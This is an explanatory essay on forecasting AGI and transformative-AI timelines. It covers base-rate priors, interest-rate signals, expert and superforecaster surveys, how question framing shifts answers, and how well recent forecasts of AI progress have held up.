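Tom Davidson extended Laplace's rule in a report on "semi-informative priors", which Karnofsky summarises in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Davidson asked what someone could predict in 2021 knowing only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't succeeded.

Investment matters because a year of AI research in 2026 involves far more work than a year in 1960. If research has grown by 10% a year and continues to do so, the next four years will produce nearly a third of all AI research done by the end of 2030. Computing power has grown much faster. If the largest training runs are now 25 orders of magnitude bigger than the first ones, and each order of magnitude counts as one failed attempt, there have been 25 failures so far. Growth of 5x a year would add 2.8 attempts in four years, so Laplace's rule gives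 a chance of 2.8/28.8, or about 10%. If growth slows to 2.5x a year, the chance is about 6%.

The start date also matters less when the forecaster counts research or computation instead of years, because nearly all of both is recent. Assuming that people have been trying to build AGI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago would cut the 5% to 0.04% if the forecaster counted years, but would hardly change an estimate based on research or computation.

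Davidson's best guess was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. He gave 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. If the 8% is spread evenly over the years from 2021 to 2036, it comes to about 2% for any four-year period.

Karnofsky uses these numbers to work out how strong the case for early AI has to be. To raise a 5% chance of AI by 2030 to 10%, the evidence has to be about twice as likely if AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To raise it to 50%, the evidence has to be 19 times as likely. Starting from 2%, the factors are about 5 and 49. Such a prior leaves out everything people have learned about AI, so it can't refute a forecast based on that knowledge.

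Another starting point is the world economy, which has grown by a few per cent a year for about 200 years. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 2% chance that growth will reach 30% a year or more in the next four years. Karnofsky wrote that the record made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. His main counterargument was that growth had mostly sped up over the whole of history, and that extending this acceleration implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Even 2043 is more than a decade too late for a four-year forecast.

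### Does not knowing make a short wait plausible?

Some people argue for short timelines from ignorance. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so nobody can rule out a wait of two to five years, and therefore such a wait is plausible. But nobody can rule out a wait of 42 to 45 years either. The probability depends on how the forecaster spreads the ignorance:

| Treated as equally likely | Arrival in two to five years | Arrival within four years |
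|---|---|---|
| Every year in the next 100 | 3% | 4% |
| Every doubling of the wait, from 1 to 1,000 years | 13% | 20% |
| Every doubling of the wait, from 1 to 100 years | 20% | 30% |

Whether a short wait looks plausible therefore depends on which row one chooses, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, has made a better version of the argument. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, quotes him as writing in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Christiano added that strong quantitative signs against an early arrival had disappeared. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of an early arrival at 1% because AI couldn't finish tasks longer than a few minutes. Now that it can,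 they should raise it to at least what it would have been without that reason. Going much higher requires evidence for an early date, such as a short doubling time.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that, because of the uncertainty, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He gives 10% to the next three years and about 20% to the next five, which implies around 15% for the next four.

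Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree, and each of them should allow that someone else may see more clearly. His second is that most of them are very unsure themselves. Ord suggests that averaging the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo gave 50% to the first four years, so the average is at least 17%, even if the other two gave those years 0%. But the average depends on who is in the group. Adding three people as sceptical as Erdil would reduce Kokotajlo's contribution to 8%.

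One reply to Ord is that short timelines deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because the world has prepared least for them. He agrees about governments. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for the other 80%. But Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival and neglecting slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and founding a research field can take longer. This is an argument about how to spend time and money, and it isn't evidence that transformative AI will arrive early. A planner can sensibly put half the budget into an outcome with a 15% chance.

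### What interest rates would show

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract lenders. Economists often write the interest rate after inflation as:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth rate of people's consumption, ρ (rho) is their impatience, and θ (theta) is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives one of 31%.

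If investors think growth might jump from 2% to 30% after four years, then on these assumptions a 10% chance of the jump raises a ten-year bond's yearly rate from 3% to about 3.8%. A 50% chance raises it to about 8%, and certainty raises it to about 20%.

The US government doesn't pay anything like 8% above inflation, so bond investors as a group don't seem to think an economic explosion by 2030 is as likely as not. They could still give it a 10% chance. That would raise rates by about 0.8 points, but heavy government borrowing can easily move rates by as much, and nobody could tell how much of the change came from AI.

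The formula also assumes that savers will share in the growth. If they expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get rich, they have reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Investors may also be wrong. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 disagrees with bond investors only if they also expect the economy to boom soon afterwards.

Spending on AI seems to point the other way, but it shows only that the companies expect to sell a great deal of AI, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will transform society. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors are informed and have their own money at risk. But Wiblin notes that the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if its revenue keeps growing at its recent pace for another couple of years.

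### Who expects what

The table lists forecasts from several groups and individuals. The panel's answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Several of the newest dates come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast: Christiano's from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo's and Erdil's from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and Patel's own from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

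| Who | Date of forecast | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
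| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | about 2000 | AGI | late 2020s |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | AGI | probably in three to five years |
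| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2025 | AI like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows progress | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
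| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views are much closer than their reputations suggest. Patel had planned their conversation as a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Both also thought that a 20% chance warrants much the same preparation as a 50% chance.

Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, the world could by then have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he is calling for the industry to slow down, so his forecast is probably not advertising.

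### Why the answers differ by decades

Some of the gap is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences between the questions. The Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so falling short in a single occupation would delay it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, only requires AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his median forecast is 2034.

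The condition "before 2100" matters too. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which is about 20% overall. Without the condition, the experts' median arrival date would be in the late 2050s.

The same experts also judged how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. On average they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. That is well above the chance they gave AGI by 2040, partly because the AGI figure is a median and the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up. But the difference also makes sense if AI can transform society without passing the Institute's AGI test. The widely quoted date of 2050 is therefore a poor guide to when these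 experts expect transformative AI.

Sarma and colleagues find that presenting the same milestone differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A question can also measure the wrong thing. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 20% of the others to call it rapid, should have answered 20% for "rapid" despite giving it no chance of happening. The Institute had to revise its report after readers pointed this out. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI.

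Medians can also mislead about the time between two milestones. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that he expected AI to automate all AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and to beat every human on the job in about 2033. Yet he thought the gap between the two would probably be less than a year. These forecasts are consistent. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with the two milestones arriving in 2029 and 2033, in 2030 and 2031, or in 2035 and 2036. The medians are 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures.

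Surveys also go out of date quickly. When the Institute's latest round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The round also came half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, which moved Lifland's median by about three years.

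The AI Impacts survey is older still. Researchers answered it in 2023, before the first reasoning models, but a journal published the results only in October 2025. In the 2022 survey the two medians had been 2060 and 2164, so one year of progress brought them forward by 13 and 48 years. Quoting 2047 as AI researchers' current view assumes that their median forecast has not changed in the three years since they answered.

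### Older predictions of imminent AI

A sceptic can argue that people have predicted thinking machines for as long as AI research has existed, and that because those forecasts have always failed, there is little reason to believe the latest ones. Hans Moravec, for instance, wrongly forecast in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010.

Karnofsky reports on Open Philanthropy's review of this history. Expectations were highest, and too high, between 1956 and 1973, though later writers often exaggerate them. After about 1973, few experts spoke of expecting human-level AI soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs. Karnofsky concludes that there was one main period of excessive forecasts about human-level AI, rather than one in every decade.

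That weakens the objection, since a single episode can't establish much of a pattern, but it does show that the people building AI can be badly wrong about how far they have to go. They may also have a financial motive to predict that AGI is near. Fortune (2025) reported that many academics regard the company leaders' claims as marketing, and noted that such predictions help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Marcus accuses Amodei of quietly moving his dates from 2025–2026 to 2026–2027 when AGI failed to appear.

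In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. No current system fits that description, and 2026 will end in a few weeks without one. The forecast can still come true in 2027.

### How recent forecasts have done

Many forecasts about AI have held up well. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged six years later that overall they had been "just right". AI had progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. The forecasts in the next survey, in mid-2022, were less accurate.

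Epoch AI compared a survey's forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

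Forecasts looking further ahead did worse. In October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
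| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently solved in September 2026, but not yet formally checked |

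Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters have had plenty of practice with questions about AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on catastrophic risks. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology that improves this quickly.

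Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, though usually faster than the median. He says this was partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between what the old and new trends implied. He also thought too much in percentage points. Early on, a benchmark score can keep doubling at a steady rate, so going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will therefore guess far too low.

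The six misses are related. If the faster trend continues, scores, time horizons and probably revenue will all exceed expectations, so a forecaster who misjudged the trend would get most of the table wrong. AI companies were also working hard on the things these questions measured. Todd's evidence is good reason to distrust the slow forecasts that superforecasters made in 2025, but it doesn't show that superforecasters will underestimate everything about AI.

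Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to longer forecasts, "four years" would mean four to 12 years. Nobody can check this yet because it is too soon to judge their AGI forecasts. The factor may not apply to AGI, since short-term statements about one's own products are easier to get right.

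### Four-year forecasts from 2022 and 2023

Anyone who said in 2022 that AI would transform society by 2026 was wrong. Such forecasts were rare then, even among people worried about AI. Cotra's update that year, for example, gave transformative AI only a 15% chance by 2030.

Two forecasts from 2023 reach their deadlines next year. In May 2023 an Epoch AI researcher put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1%, defining it by a leap in world output or a collapse in population. With months to go, that estimate looks right. In November 2023 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by 2027 AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. That hasn't happened, but it looks more likely than it did a year ago, and he now expects superintelligence in 2027.

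Both men could be right, since one forecast was about the economy and the other about what AI can do. People with short timelines have predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately. Christiano wrote in March 2026 that progress was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021.

The direction in which forecasters revise their dates is also informative. In 2023 Erdil's median for automating remote work was about 2063, and by 2025 it was 2045. His median for full automation, a slightly different question, is now 2040, so his date has moved more than twenty years earlier in three years. Forecasters who expect their next revision to be earlier should make it now, so repeatedly moving a date earlier suggests that the first date was too late. Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and then earlier again, which is closer to what one would expect from someone reacting to surprises.

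None of this settles how far to trust Erdil or Kokotajlo. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts for testing anyone's calibration. One more result won't help much. If no AI better than every human expert exists by 2029, the odds should shift towards Erdil's view by a factor of about 1.6, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it at most 50%. If one does exist, the odds should shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5.

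### Is being right about benchmarks enough?

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks were right about its effect on the economy. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. By October 2026, according to The Economist, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Hardly anyone had predicted this, and few people outside mathematics would have noticed it in their daily lives.

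Wiblin describes a test of whether AI can do an ordinary job, in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let one run a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and sold over $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way of cooking, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so this was at least a partial success. But it suggests that someone could have predicted every maths score correctly and still have expected AI managers years too early.

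Christiano draws a more worrying lesson from mathematics. BetaKit reports that he called October's results a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Machine-learning research is messier than maths and needs more computing power, but the companies are investing far more in automating it. If he is right, benchmark forecasters have been tracking what matters most, and few effects will be visible in the economy until late in the process.

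Alexander forecasts AI's ability and its use separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, and a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after that. If the two are independent, there is about a 6% chance that both happen, in which case AI would be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. The chance of reaching that level by then is slightly higher, because AI could also arrive in 2028 or 2029 and be adopted very quickly. It is higher still if AI that arrives early also spreads unusually fast, as it might after an intelligence explosion.
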